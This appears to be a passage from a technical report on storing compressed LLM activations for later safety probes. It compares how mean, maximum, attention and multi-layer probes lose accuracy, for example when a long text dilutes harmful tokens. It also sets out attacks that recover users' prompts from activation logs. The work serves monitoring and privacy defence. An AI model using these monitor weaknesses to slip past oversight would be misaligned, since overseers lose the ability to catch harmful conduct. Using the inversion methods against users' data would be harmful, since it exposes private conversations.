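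Suppose the sketch has ℓ = 2 rows and the activations are (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 1). The first two fill the rows, with squared lengths of 9 and 4. Subtracting 4 from each leaves 5 and 0. The third activation fills the empty row, giving 5 and 1, and subtracting 1 from each leaves 4 and 0. The true totals along the two directions are 9 and 5, so the sketch is too low by 5 in each. Every subtraction removes the same amount from all ℓ rows, so the error in any direction can't exceed the total squared length divided by ℓ, here 14/2 = 7. *Even Simpler Deterministic Matrix Sketching* (Liberty, 2022) proves the method's guarantee in one line by applying the subtraction to the covariance matrix itself.

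The subtraction is necessary because, without it, a new behavior that appears gradually would always be the weakest direction and would be dropped each time, before it could accumulate. *Coresets and Sketches* (2016) gives this kind of drift as the reason for the step. For developers who care only about recent traffic, *Optimal Matrix Sketching over Sliding Windows* (2024) describes versions that cover a moving window instead of the whole history.

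*Revisiting Co-Occurring Directions* (2020) gives a tighter bound, which divides the squared length outside the top k directions by ℓ − k. In the example with 100 loud directions and ℓ = 512, this bound limits the error to about 1.3% of the variance in a loud direction, but the same error could be 20 times the variance in a quiet one. Frequent Directions therefore favors the same signals as PCA.

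*Frequent Directions* (2015) tested its method on synthetic data and a dataset about birds. The method estimated covariance more accurately than random methods, which did worse at small sketch sizes than a sketch containing only zeros. However, it took half an hour to process a million vectors of 10,000 numbers, or about 560 vectors a second. The accelerator in the cost estimates processes 2,000 tokens a second, so a developer would need faster hardware or would have to sketch only a sample of the traffic.

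None of these summaries can identify the conversation that caused a change or show that a few extreme cases exist. For example, a set of four scores of −1 and four of 1 has the same mean (0) and variance (1) as a set of six scores of 0, one of −2 and one of 2, but only the second set contains a score above a threshold of 1.5. If one token in 10,000 scores six standard deviations above the mean of the rest, the overall mean rises by 0.0006 standard deviations and the variance by 0.36%. An ordinary change in the mix of users could easily hide both increases.

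Storing a separate mean activation for each conversation restores the link to individual users and takes little storage, about 16 bytes per token for a 1,000-token conversation. A mean-pooled linear probe needs only this mean. However, a harmful passage of ten tokens in such a conversation would shift the mean by only a hundredth of its effect on a single token's activation.

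## Which monitors survive compression, and how to test it

The damage from a compression error depends on how a monitor combines tokens, coordinates and layers. A mean-pooled linear probe averages out many random errors, a monitor that takes a maximum picks out the largest error, and an attention probe can magnify errors exponentially. No published study appears to have compared these designs on the same compressed log. The sensitivities below are therefore calculated from theory, assuming normally distributed scores, and the measurements on safety monitors come from uncompressed activations.

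### Averaging before storage

A mean-pooled linear probe needs only one averaged activation per text, and storing only that average shrinks the log of a 10,000-token text by a factor of 10,000. If the log keeps every token's activation instead, averaging the probe's scores reduces errors that are independent across tokens by a factor of 100, but does not reduce errors that all the tokens share.

Averaging over a long text dilutes the signal from a single harmful token. Suppose the scores of harmless tokens have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a 10,000-token text contains one harmful token that scores 6 on average. That token raises the text's mean score by 0.0006. Even if the other scores vary independently, the mean has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the separation is only 0.06 standard deviations. The AUROC is 0.52, and recall at a 1% false positive rate is 1.2%. To reach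 a separation of 3 standard deviations, a later linear probe would have to give the harmful token a score of 300.

Averaging short blocks is a compromise. Suppose a harmful passage has ten consecutive tokens that each score 3, and the log stores the average of every ten tokens. The separation is 9.5 if the passage fills one block exactly, but only 4.7 in each block if it is split evenly between two. Starting a new ten-token block every five tokens doubles the storage but guarantees that some block contains at least eight of the ten harmful tokens, for a separation of at least 7.6. A single harmful token scoring 6 still has a separation of only 1.9.

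For monitoring passages, storing the average of each block of tokens can use the space better than storing every token separately. At 256 bytes per token, a ten-token block gets 2,560 bytes, which is 2.5 bits for each of the average's 8,192 coordinates. In the equal-noise example, rounding to 2 bits per coordinate lowered a separation of 6 only to 5.6, whereas fitting each token into 256 bytes lowered it to 2.4 at best.

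Logging only some tokens has a similar drawback. Karvonen and colleagues suggest recording activations at every J-th token to save bandwidth when checking which model a company serves. Keeping every tenth token should hardly affect a mean-pooled probe on a long text, but it would miss a single harmful token nine times out of ten.

Researchers who save activations for their own experiments also have to choose how to compress them. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) could not store full activations for thousands of images across six models, so it compressed them before training probes. It warns that the choice of compression limits the claims the results can support.

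### Maximum and rolling-window probes

A maximum probe needs a record of every token, but it can find the harmful token that averaging obscures. For texts of 10,000 harmless tokens, a threshold of 4.75 gives a 1% false positive rate, and the harmful token's score exceeds that threshold 89% of the time.

Compression adds an error to each of the 10,000 scores, and the largest error is typically almost four standard deviations above zero. The table shows the effect for different values of r, the variance of the error divided by the score's original variance. It assumes errors are independent between tokens.

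| r | Harmful token caught, threshold reset to a 1% FPR | Harmless texts flagged, threshold left at 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 41% |
| 1 | 31% | 98% |

With r = 1 and an unchanged threshold, the monitor flags nearly every long text. The same error would do little harm in a one-token text, where recall at a 1% FPR would fall from more than 99.9% to 97%.

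One badly stored token can spoil a maximum taken over a text's tokens. The first token is likely to be stored badly because it often has massive activations. A developer can leave it out of the maximum or store its largest values separately.

A rolling-window probe averages the scores of neighboring tokens before taking the maximum. Cunningham and colleagues train their probe on these averages so that one spuriously high token score cannot flag a whole exchange. Averaging also reduces the effect of compression error. For the ten-token passage, a ten-token window has a separation of 9.5. Independent errors with r = 1 lower this to 6.7, and the probe still catches about 97% of such passages at a 1% FPR. A fixed projection would do worse if neighboring tokens have similar activations, because their errors would also be similar.

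Another design takes the maximum of each coordinate over all the tokens, then applies a linear probe to the resulting vector. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) used this pooling in most experiments. If each coordinate has a fixed scale, taking the maximum before or after rounding gives the same value, so pooling adds no error beyond the rounding error.

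Random projection does not work with this design, because it mixes the coordinates before the maximum over tokens is taken. For example, two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a coordinate-wise maximum of (1, 1), which a probe with weights (1, 1) scores as 2. Projecting each token onto (1, 1) first gives 1 for both, so the maximum is 1. A developer using this kind of probe has to pool the activations before projecting them.

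### Attention probes

An attention probe computes a value, v·x, and a relevance, q·x, for each token. Its score is the average of the values, weighted by the exponential of the relevance. An error of 1 in q·x therefore multiplies a token's weight by 2.7, and an error of 3 multiplies it by 20.

Suppose one harmful token in a 10,000-token text has a relevance of 12 and all the others have 0. The harmful token then receives 94% of the total weight. Adding random errors to the other tokens' relevance reduces that share to 91% if the errors have a standard deviation of 1, 69% if it is 2, and 15% if it is 3. The errors average zero, but they still raise the other tokens' combined weight because the exponential increases some weights far more than it decreases others. Retraining on compressed activations could give the probe a smaller q, which would limit the errors but also spread the weight over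 more tokens.

An average activation is not enough to compute the attention weights, so the log has to include data for every token. For an existing attention probe, two numbers per token are enough for each attention head. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini has ten heads by default, which would take 40 bytes per token at 16 bits per number.

### Nonlinear and recurrent probes

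Whether a nonlinear probe can use an averaged activation depends on whether it averages before or after its nonlinear step. The probes in *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) average the activations over a prompt before applying a polynomial, so one stored vector is enough. Kramár and colleagues' multilayer probes apply a small neural network to each token and then average the outputs, so an averaged activation is not enough. For example, if a hidden unit replaces negative numbers with zero, inputs of −2 and 2 give outputs of 0 and 2, which average 1, but the average input, 0, gives an output of 0.

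Oldfield and colleagues' polynomials start with an ordinary linear probe and add terms such as (u·x)², where u is a learned direction. Higher powers magnify errors. If compression raises u·x by 10%, its square rises by 21% and its cube by 33%. Random errors also no longer average to zero, because an error with variance σ² raises the average square by σ². Similarly, a hidden unit whose true input is 0 outputs 0.4σ on average, because it passes on positive errors and sets negative ones to 0.

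If this bias is the same for every text, a new threshold can correct it. But rounding error after rotation grows with the length of the activation vector, so texts with longer vectors could get higher scores. On some models, the polynomial probe was up to 10% more accurate than a linear probe for particular categories of harmful prompts. Because the polynomial probe adds its terms one at a time, a developer could measure how much compression damages each term and drop those that no longer help.

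The recurrent probe for Beam needs every token in order because it updates its memory at each one, so a gap in the log can affect all later scores. Khatri's library can create such gaps when a queue fills up, because it discards the oldest activations by default, or the newest under an alternative setting.

The Beam probe also first divides each activation by the root mean square of its coordinates. If a log keeps only some principal components, the root mean square computed from them is too small, so the remaining coordinates come out too large. Storing each activation's original norm fixes this and adds 2 bytes per token.

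### Probes that read many layers

A probe can read the activations from several layers joined into one vector. In a model with 80 layers of 8,192 numbers each, joining all the layers gives a vector with 655,360 coordinates. Under equal noise, projecting this vector to 512 random dimensions lowers a separation of 6 to 0.17, whereas projecting a single layer to 512 dimensions lowers it to 1.5.

Each layer of a model adds to the same running sum, so the layers are closely related and the real loss should be smaller. An encoder fitted to all the layers could store what they share only once. But the equal-noise result shows why a developer can't just divide a single-layer budget among them. Splitting 256 bytes across 80 layers leaves about 3 bytes for each. Giving every layer its own 256 bytes takes 20,480 bytes per token, which is more than one uncompressed layer. Replay is therefore more attractive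 for these probes than for any others.

### How fragile monitors are before compression

Some monitors fail on long prompts even with full activations. Kramár and colleagues placed harmful cybersecurity requests before, after or within large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts in the same test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. All the probes in the table were trained only on shorter texts.

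| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, then maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Maximum for each of 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

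The mean-pooled probe fails, as expected from the dilution example. A 90-token request in a 900,000-token prompt is only one token in 10,000. A log of averaged activations would therefore support only the mean-pooled probe, which missed almost every long attack. The maximum over 20 heads flags most harmless prompts, even without compression error.

The attention probe failed partly because of how it was trained. A version trained on long prompts missed 1.3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts, but it cost 22 times as much to train.

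Averaging works better for conduct that depends on a whole conversation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which the model's answer could have serious consequences. Attention pooling, mean pooling and a score-weighted average worked best. Probes on the last token consistently did poorly, and maximum probes did relatively well on only one dataset. The best pooling method varies with the concept, which is a reason to store short blocks if it isn't yet known which concepts will be monitored later.

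These probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on unfamiliar datasets, but the best one caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% FPR. The best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues identify it in a separate post as a prompted Llama 70B. If scores are normally distributed, a recall of 43% corresponds to a separation of about 2.15 standard deviations. An independent compression error with r = 0.5 would then reduce recall to 28% but lower AUROC by only about 0.04.

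*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the same high-stakes data. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.885 to 0.996 on texts similar to the training data but fell by 0.20 to 0.28 on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations between people and an AI assistant. A mean-pooled probe did best there, at 0.774, and the two last-token probes did worst, at about 0.69. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe reached about 0.96 on the same dataset, possibly because they used a larger model.

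Llorente-Saguer's study of harmful requests shows that a monitor with a high AUROC can still miss most of them at a low FPR. A 9-billion-parameter safety classifier that reads text had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful requests at a 1% FPR. Two linear probes had average AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.975 across 12 small models, with recalls of 80% and 71%. When a probe from the base version of Gemma 3 was applied to the instruction-tuned version, its AUROC was 0.057 lower than that of the tuned version's own probe, and its recall was 18% instead of 75%.

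The probe's direction also depended on pooling. In the same layer of the same model, coordinate-wise maximum pooling and last-token pooling gave directions 73 degrees apart on average. Each direction still had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99 on activations pooled the other way. So a log that preserves the direction of one successful probe for harmful intent may lose much of the direction that another such probe uses.

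### Comparing scores in pairs

To test a compression method, a developer runs the monitor on the same harmful and harmless texts twice, once with the full activations and once with the compressed ones. Pairing each text's two scores makes small losses easier to detect. Suppose a monitor catches 750 of 1,000 harmful texts before compression and 720 after it. If the two results came from separate samples of 1,000 texts, the difference of 3 percentage points would have a standard error of about 2 points and could easily be chance. With paired scores, the developer might find that the monitor now misses 40 texts it caught before and catches 10 it missed before, which reduces the standard error to 0.7 points.

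*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) studies rounded model weights by running the same tokens through the original and compressed models and applying the same frozen sparse autoencoder to both sets of activations. A paired test of an activation log would keep the model fixed and change only the stored activations.

The developer can also measure r directly from the paired scores by dividing the variance of the score changes by the original variance within each class. The developer then compares the observed separation with the one that the formula for independent errors predicts. A lower observed separation indicates that the compression error is related to the score or differs between harmful and harmless texts.

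Before attributing a loss to compression, the developer should check the logging system. For cache compression, *Attention-Weighted Value Projection for KV-Cache Compression* (2026) recommends checking that a projection that keeps all the dimensions reproduces the original results, and the same check suits activation logs. If the results differ, the software may be reading the wrong tensor or assigning activations to the wrong request. Khatri notes that vLLM combines tokens from many requests in one array and changes their positions at every step, so a logging system has to work out each time which row belongs to which request.

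A further control shows whether compression adds noise or deletes signal. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) rounded the residual stream at one block in each of 12 models. They compared the real rounding error with random noise of the same size, and with the same errors after randomly flipping their signs. Both substitutes did much less damage than the real error to the models' ability to use information in the prompt. Without rotation, a few large values forced a coarse rounding step, so many small values were set to zero together. The study measured the models' performance, not probe scores, but a developer can apply the same control to a probe.

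### How many harmless texts a threshold needs

The developer should set the threshold on harmless traffic that was not used to train the probe, fit the compression or measure the final result. Testing the compressed scores with both the old threshold and a new one helps explain any loss in performance. If the new threshold removes the loss, the cause was shifted scores, but any loss that remains suggests missing information.

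Under Gao's calibration rule, 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 0.1% requires at least 2,995 harmless texts. With exactly 2,995, the threshold has to be the highest score in the sample, but a larger sample allows a lower threshold. The table shows the effect for a monitor with a separation of 4.

| Harmless texts in the sample | Threshold | Average FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | Highest score | 0.03% | 72% |
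| 10,000 | 5th highest | 0.05% | 76% |
| 100,000 | 84th highest | 0.08% | 80% |
| Unlimited | Exact 0.1% point | 0.1% | 82% |

With the smallest sample, uncertainty about the threshold lowers the monitor's recall by ten points. If researchers used 100,000 harmless texts to test the original activations but only 2,995 to test the compressed ones, they could mistake this loss for an effect of compression.

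Measuring the resulting FPR requires a separate set of harmless texts. At a true rate of 0.1%, 10,000 texts produce about ten false alarms, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100,000 texts, there are about 100 false alarms, and the interval narrows to roughly 0.08% to 0.12%. Alfano and colleagues report that none of their three language-model monitors flagged any of 3,217 harmless coding sessions at the 1% setting, but the upper end of the 95% interval is still 0.12%, so this result doesn't rule out a true rate of 0.1%.

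The calibration texts also have to match the unit the operator reviews. If an agent task contains 100 requests, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, almost 10% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one. An operator who reviews whole tasks should therefore calibrate on the highest score in each task.

Coarse rounding can give many texts the same score. If 2% of harmless texts share the threshold score, flagging scores at or above the threshold adds 2 percentage points to the false positive rate. Gao avoids this by flagging only scores above the threshold, which keeps the false positive guarantee but may lower recall.

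The false-alarm guarantee holds only if the harmless calibration texts come from the same distribution as later traffic. In Gao's test with agents that could encounter malicious instructions, the two main activation-based monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0% at thresholds meant to allow 10%. A mean-pooled monitor in the same experiment had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 harmful cases at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. With only 38 cases, its true recall could be as high as about 8%.

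Comparing methods by AUROC can also lead a developer to choose the wrong one. In another of Gao's experiments, retraining a monitor to focus on low false positive rates (FPRs) lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the setting meant to give a 10% FPR, recall rose from 78% to 81% and the observed FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao treats this as exploratory because the test results were already known. Even so, developers should compare compression methods by their recall at the FPR the monitor will use.

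### Unfamiliar data and later probes

A log has to work for traffic and probes that did not exist when the developer chose the compression method. The test data should therefore include long prompts, conversations with many turns, other languages and new kinds of attack, with separate results for each. The harmless texts should be just as varied. Kramár and colleagues, for instance, tested ordinary traffic separately from harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

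Duplicates can make unfamiliar data look more different from the training data than it is. Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests in a published dataset also appeared in its training set. The developer should also remove such duplicates from the data used to fit the compression, since a learned basis could otherwise include directions taken from the test texts.

To imitate future probes, the developer can divide the monitored concepts into two groups, using one, perhaps harmful requests and deception, to choose the compression method and its size. The developer then tests that choice on the other group, perhaps reward hacking and high-stakes conversations, only once it is final. Holding out concepts matters most for learned projections, because the components that help detect an unfamiliar kind of deception may rank low by variance, as Yoo and Skapars found.

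For each concept in the second group, three tests are useful: training and testing a probe on full activations, applying the same probe to the compressed log, and training a new probe on the compressed log. If only the new probe works on the compressed log, the information is still there, but the developer will need labeled examples in compressed form. The new probe should be trained on about as many examples as an investigator is likely to have. McKenzie and colleagues found that 32 labeled examples from the target setting raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97. A compressed log that needs thousands of examples to match these results would be much less useful after a new incident.

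Hardt and Woodruff showed in 2013 that the guarantees for a fixed random sketch can fail when an attacker chooses inputs in response to the sketch's earlier outputs.

### Testing several methods together

Practical logging will probably combine several compression steps, such as subtracting the mean, storing outliers separately, projecting and rounding. The developer should test each step alone and then the whole sequence, because the total loss may be hard to predict from the individual losses.

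The effects of projection and quantization sometimes multiply. Under equal noise, projecting 8,192 coordinates to 2,048 multiplies a separation of 6 by 0.5, giving 3, and rounding the original coordinates to 1 bit multiplies it by 0.8, giving 4.8. Using both multiplies it by 0.4, giving 2.4.

Outliers break this pattern. In the earlier example with one coordinate of 1,000, storing the outlier separately removed almost all of the heavy loss from rotation and 4-bit rounding. A developer who tested rounding only on activations without outliers would have missed most of that loss.

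Sathyanarayanan and Xu found a similar interaction in full models. They rotated the inputs to each linear layer before rounding them to 4 bits. One layer type in Qwen3-4B has a width of 9,728. The standard software could not rotate the full width at once, so they first rotated it in 19 blocks of 512, which left large outliers in place. Rotating the full width cut the model's accuracy loss on a general-knowledge quiz from 11.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

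The ratio of the largest value to the root-mean-square value was a warning sign available before rounding. It was between 7 and 47 without rotation and between 3.5 and 3.9 after full rotation, but still 7.0 after the block rotation. A logging system can compute this ratio for each activation before rounding it, and a sudden rise would be a reason to check for new outliers. These results come from models that rounded their activations in every block, so they don't predict how much a probe would lose on a log that rounds each activation once.

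A fair comparison also has to count everything the log stores, which includes the compressed coordinates, the scales for rounding, the positions and values of outliers, the original lengths and any learned basis. For a log of 256 bytes per token, one 16-bit scale, one outlier and one 16-bit length add about 8 bytes, or 3%. If each group of 32 coordinates had its own 16-bit scale, 512 coordinates would need another 32 bytes. The developer could instead use those bytes to store 64 more coordinates of 4 bits each, and only a paired test on real probes can show which choice is better.

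## What a compressed activation log reveals about users

Someone who has the model can often work out which text produced a set of activations, and compressing the activations doesn't necessarily prevent this. A developer should therefore protect an activation log at least as carefully as the conversations it came from, even though the log contains no readable words.

### Recovering text from activations

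The first successful attacks targeted text embeddings. Vec2Text, published by Morris and colleagues in 2023, generates a candidate text, then repeatedly embeds it, compares the result with the target embedding and corrects the text. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, each from a single vector.

An activation log usually gives an attacker one vector per token, which makes the task easier. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) introduced SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers a prompt one token at a time. It relies on each activation depending only on its own token and the earlier ones. The attacker runs candidates for the first token through the model until one produces the logged activation, then keeps that token fixed and does the same for the second, and so on. The attacker can use gradients, which indicate how the activation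 would change with the input, to choose which candidates to try first.

SIPIT recovered all 20 tokens of each of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small's activations, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. One prompt in ten was a random string of tokens, so the method doesn't depend on the text making sense. It also recovered every token of 10-token prompts from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. Those two models had 4-bit weights, but the attacker saw their activations at full precision.

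Nikolaou and colleagues also proved that, under standard training conditions, two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same activation, even at the last token. They compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike. In principle, one activation therefore identifies a whole prompt, but SIPIT needs the activations of all the prompt's tokens to reconstruct it.

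*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes a slower method that recovers content words almost perfectly and makes most of its errors on common function words. The method also detects its own errors, because a wrong token produces an activation that doesn't match the log. An attacker can therefore tell which reconstructions to trust without seeing the original text.

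Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, considered a safety auditor who has permission to inspect activations, as a monitoring contractor would, and secretly keeps copies. One attack uses the model's weights to search for a whole prompt at once. Another needs only examples of texts with their activations, which are used to train a separate network to translate activations into text. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, trained a similar network for GPT-2.

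| Attack | Activations | Prompt length in tokens | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, one layer | 20 | 100% of tokens |
| Słowikowski and Majewski | GPT-2 Small, last layer | 10 | 97.5% of prompts exactly |
| Bell, trained network | GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 32 | 94% of prompts exactly |
| Dong and colleagues, with weights | Llama-3-8B, middle layer | 4,112 | Token-matching score of 87 out of 100 |
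| Dong and colleagues, without weights | Llama-3.1, middle layer | 26 on average | 61% of prompts exactly |

The 4,112-token result comes from one medical prompt. In another of Dong and colleagues' examples, the attack returned "boyfriend" where the user had written "friend", an error that would do little to protect the user's privacy. The attack that doesn't use the model's weights depends heavily on its training data. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, its best token-matching score was 91 for conversations about mental health and 60 for coding prompts.

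Storing only the last token's activation gives some protection. Bell's network for reconstructing prompts from that activation got 8% of tokens right and recovered no prompt exactly. But a better attack could recover more, as Vec2Text did with embeddings. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a network trained on 2.68 million examples to reconstruct a prompt's meaning, rather than its exact words, from a single activation of Llama 3.2 1B.

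All of these attacks used uncompressed activations. No published study appears to have tried to recover text from a log of projected and rounded activations, so the risk has to be estimated from theory.

### Why compression does not anonymize

Identifying one of 100,000 possible next tokens takes about 17 bits. A 256-byte record holds 2,048 bits, about 120 times as many. An attacker usually needs fewer than 17 bits, because ordinary text is predictable. If a language model narrows the next token to the equivalent of 16 equally likely choices, 4 bits are enough to pick the right one.

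Compression error may be too large for SIPIT's recovery guarantee to apply, though that doesn't necessarily prevent recovery. Nikolaou and colleagues guarantee recovery only if the error in each activation is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair among their test prompts was 0.13 apart, while rounding an activation of length 30 to 4 bits per coordinate leaves an error of about 2.8.

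An attacker can identify a token without recovering its activation, by compressing each candidate's activation in the same way and comparing the results with the log. Suppose the log stores only the sum of an activation's two coordinates, rounded to a whole number. Three candidate tokens have activations (3.1, 1), (1, 2.2) and (0, −0.9), which give records of 4, 3 and −1. If the log contains 3, the token is the second one.

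This fails only when several plausible tokens have nearly the same record. Projection brings records closer together. In ten models, Bell found that keeping 128 chosen directions out of d multiplied the distances between prompts by roughly √(128/d). If the same rule holds for a projection from 8,192 numbers to 512, distances shrink to a quarter. The small numerical differences between the provider's hardware and the attacker's should shrink by about as much, so the right candidate should usually still be the closest match. Very coarse rounding could make some near-synonyms indistinguishable.

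The search is affordable. For the model in the cost estimates, which has 100 billion active parameters, testing all 100,000 candidates for one token takes about 50 seconds on one accelerator, so a 1,000-token text costs about $42. Trying the most likely tokens first should reduce this considerably. The same text would cost about 8 cents at 200 candidates per token, which is roughly the share of the vocabulary that SIPIT tried.

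Even a log of probe scores may reveal text to someone who has the model and the probe, because they can score candidate texts and keep those that match the log. If the log distinguishes 8,000 score levels and the candidates' scores are spread evenly over them, about 12 of 100,000 candidates will match by chance. Often only one of those 12 will make sense in context. Small numerical differences would make this attack unreliable, and storing scores to one or two digits would make it much harder.

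Averaging hinders this kind of search more than projection does. If the log stores one average for every ten tokens, the attacker has to guess all ten together, from 10⁵⁰ possible combinations. A trained network could still recover much of the meaning. Many text embeddings are averages over tokens, and Vec2Text recovered text from embeddings of this kind.

Some compressed records reveal information about users without any attack. The list of active features in a sparse autoencoder's code might include one for a particular illness or religion, and anyone with the feature labels could read it. A stored score from a probe for personal information can also be read directly.

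### What a secret projection matrix protects

To run the token-by-token search, the attacker needs the log, the model, the layer, the compression settings and any text that precedes the target. The attacker can usually recover the preceding text by starting at the first token and working forward. Because the search requires the compression settings, a developer might hope to protect the log by keeping the projection matrix R secret.

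Keeping the projection matrix R secret helps if a thief obtains only the log. It protects much less against someone who can match even a few records to known texts. Suppose the log stores one number for each two-number activation. If the attacker knows that (1, 0) produced the record 2 and (0, 1) produced −1, then R must be (2, −1). For activations of 8,192 numbers, 8,192 linearly independent examples determine the whole matrix, and a single long prompt could supply them. With rounding, the attacker needs more examples, but ordinary regression can still estimate R.

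An employee with access to the log could get these examples by sending prompts from their own account. A thief could use a system prompt that has become public, since it produces the same activations at the start of every conversation. Dong and colleagues' attack, which doesn't use the model's weights, suggests that a network given enough examples could also learn to translate the records without first solving for R.

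Even without examples, someone who steals the log can tell which records are alike. Conversations that begin with the same text have the same opening records, and a random projection approximately preserves the distances between records that differ. The thief could therefore group conversations by subject or link two accounts that repeatedly send the same document.

*PermLLM* (2024), a system for running a model without showing the user's data to the model's provider, relies on a related secret, the order in which it shuffles the coordinates of its internal vectors. The attention scores alone have more than 2¹¹⁷ possible orders, but according to the paper, the method has no information-theoretic proof of security. The equations for R show that a huge number of possible secrets doesn't rule out a shortcut to finding the right one.

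Ordinary encryption protects a stolen log better. It hides the similarities between records as well as their values, and an attacker who knows some of the original records still can't recover the key. Decryption restores every record exactly, so probes lose no accuracy. The records are exposed only while an analyst is using them.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one item in a dataset, whatever else they know. Let A be a randomized procedure that turns a dataset into an output. A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one item and any set S of possible outputs,

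Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When ε is small, the output is almost equally likely with or without the item. δ allows for a small chance that this limit fails, typically one in a million.

Differential privacy conflicts with monitoring individuals. Suppose the log is private with respect to the content of each text, and an analyst uses it to decide whether to flag one text. The probability of flagging that text if its content is harmful can't be more than e^ε times the probability of flagging it if its content is harmless, plus δ. This limit holds for every probe and compression method.

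| ε, protecting a whole text | Highest possible recall at 1% FPR | Highest possible recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 20% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

A useful monitor therefore needs a large ε, which promises the user little. Practical methods also do worse than these limits.

The Gaussian mechanism is the standard way to make vectors private. The logging system first clips each vector, shortening any that is longer than 1, and then adds independent bell-curve noise to every coordinate. The noise has to match the sensitivity Δ, the most that one item can change the output. *Privacy via the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform* (2012), which adds the noise after a random projection, proves that a standard deviation of

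σ = Δ√(2(ln(1/(2δ)) + ε))/ε

is enough. Adding or removing one clipped vector changes a sum by at most 1, so Δ is 1. With ε = 1 and δ at one in a million, σ is about 5.3. Hiding which of two vectors the log contains takes twice as much noise, because two vectors of length 1 can be 2 apart.

In a vector of length 1 with 512 coordinates, a typical coordinate is about 0.04, so noise of 5.3 is 120 times as large. The noise also causes an error of 5.3 in the score of a probe with weights of length 1. If harmful and harmless tokens differ by 0.1 on average, the separation is at most 0.02 standard deviations of the noise, and the AUROC is 0.505. Protecting a whole text of 1,000 tokens, rather than each token separately, raises the noise to about 168.

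Noise distorts averages much less than individual records. The average of 10,000 noisy records has an error of 0.053 along any direction, and the average of a million has an error of 0.0053, small enough to detect a shift of 0.1 in overall traffic. If the operator computes an exact total first and adds noise only once, the error in the average of 10,000 records falls to 0.0005. Differential privacy therefore suits summaries of a traffic stream far better than a log of individual tokens. But if the noise protects each token separately, an attacker could average 10,000 tokens from one account and recover the subject they share.

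The privacy guarantee also depends on clipping to bound the sensitivity. *DeepInvert* (2026) tested a defense that adds noise without doing this properly. At the same nominal ε of 15, activations were about 6.5 times as large as the noise in Llama-3-8B and 1.5 times as large in Qwen3.5-27B, and the attack worked better on Llama.

Smaller amounts of noise may stop particular attacks but give no formal guarantee. Bell added noise to GPT-2's activations and retrained the attacking network for each defense. With equal noise in every coordinate, the attacking network recovered 23% of 32-token prompts exactly and got 95% of tokens right. With noise adjusted to how much each coordinate affects the model's predictions, it recovered none of the prompts and 1% of tokens.

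Noise strong enough to hide the prompt also disrupted the model's predictions. Bell tested 1,536 combinations of model, layer and noise setting and found none where the model still chose its usual next token at least half the time while the best attacker identified the right prompt at most half the time. Adding noise to a log is somewhat easier, because the model has already used the clean activations and the noise affects only the probes run afterward. Bell didn't test probes, so it is unknown whether some of those settings would suit monitoring.

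Bell's experiments also show why a defense needs testing against an attacker who knows how it works. One type of noise for Mistral-7B lowered the success rate of a simple attack to 7%, but an attacker who knew which directions contained the noise ignored those directions and identified the right prompt every time.

### When projection itself is private

Blocki and colleagues proved in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform Itself Preserves Differential Privacy* (2012) that a random projection can provide differential privacy without added noise. In their main example, the data is a graph, such as a social network, and the guarantee hides whether any one connection exists. The method first alters the data slightly so that no single connection influences the result too much.

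An activation log doesn't meet the conditions for this guarantee. The privacy comes from the randomness of the matrix R, so R has to stay secret, but an analyst needs R to apply a frozen probe. Once R is known, the same activation always gives the same record and different activations generally give different ones, so differential privacy fails completely. A log also projects every token separately and reuses the same matrix, whereas Blocki and colleagues' projection combines many people's data into each output number.

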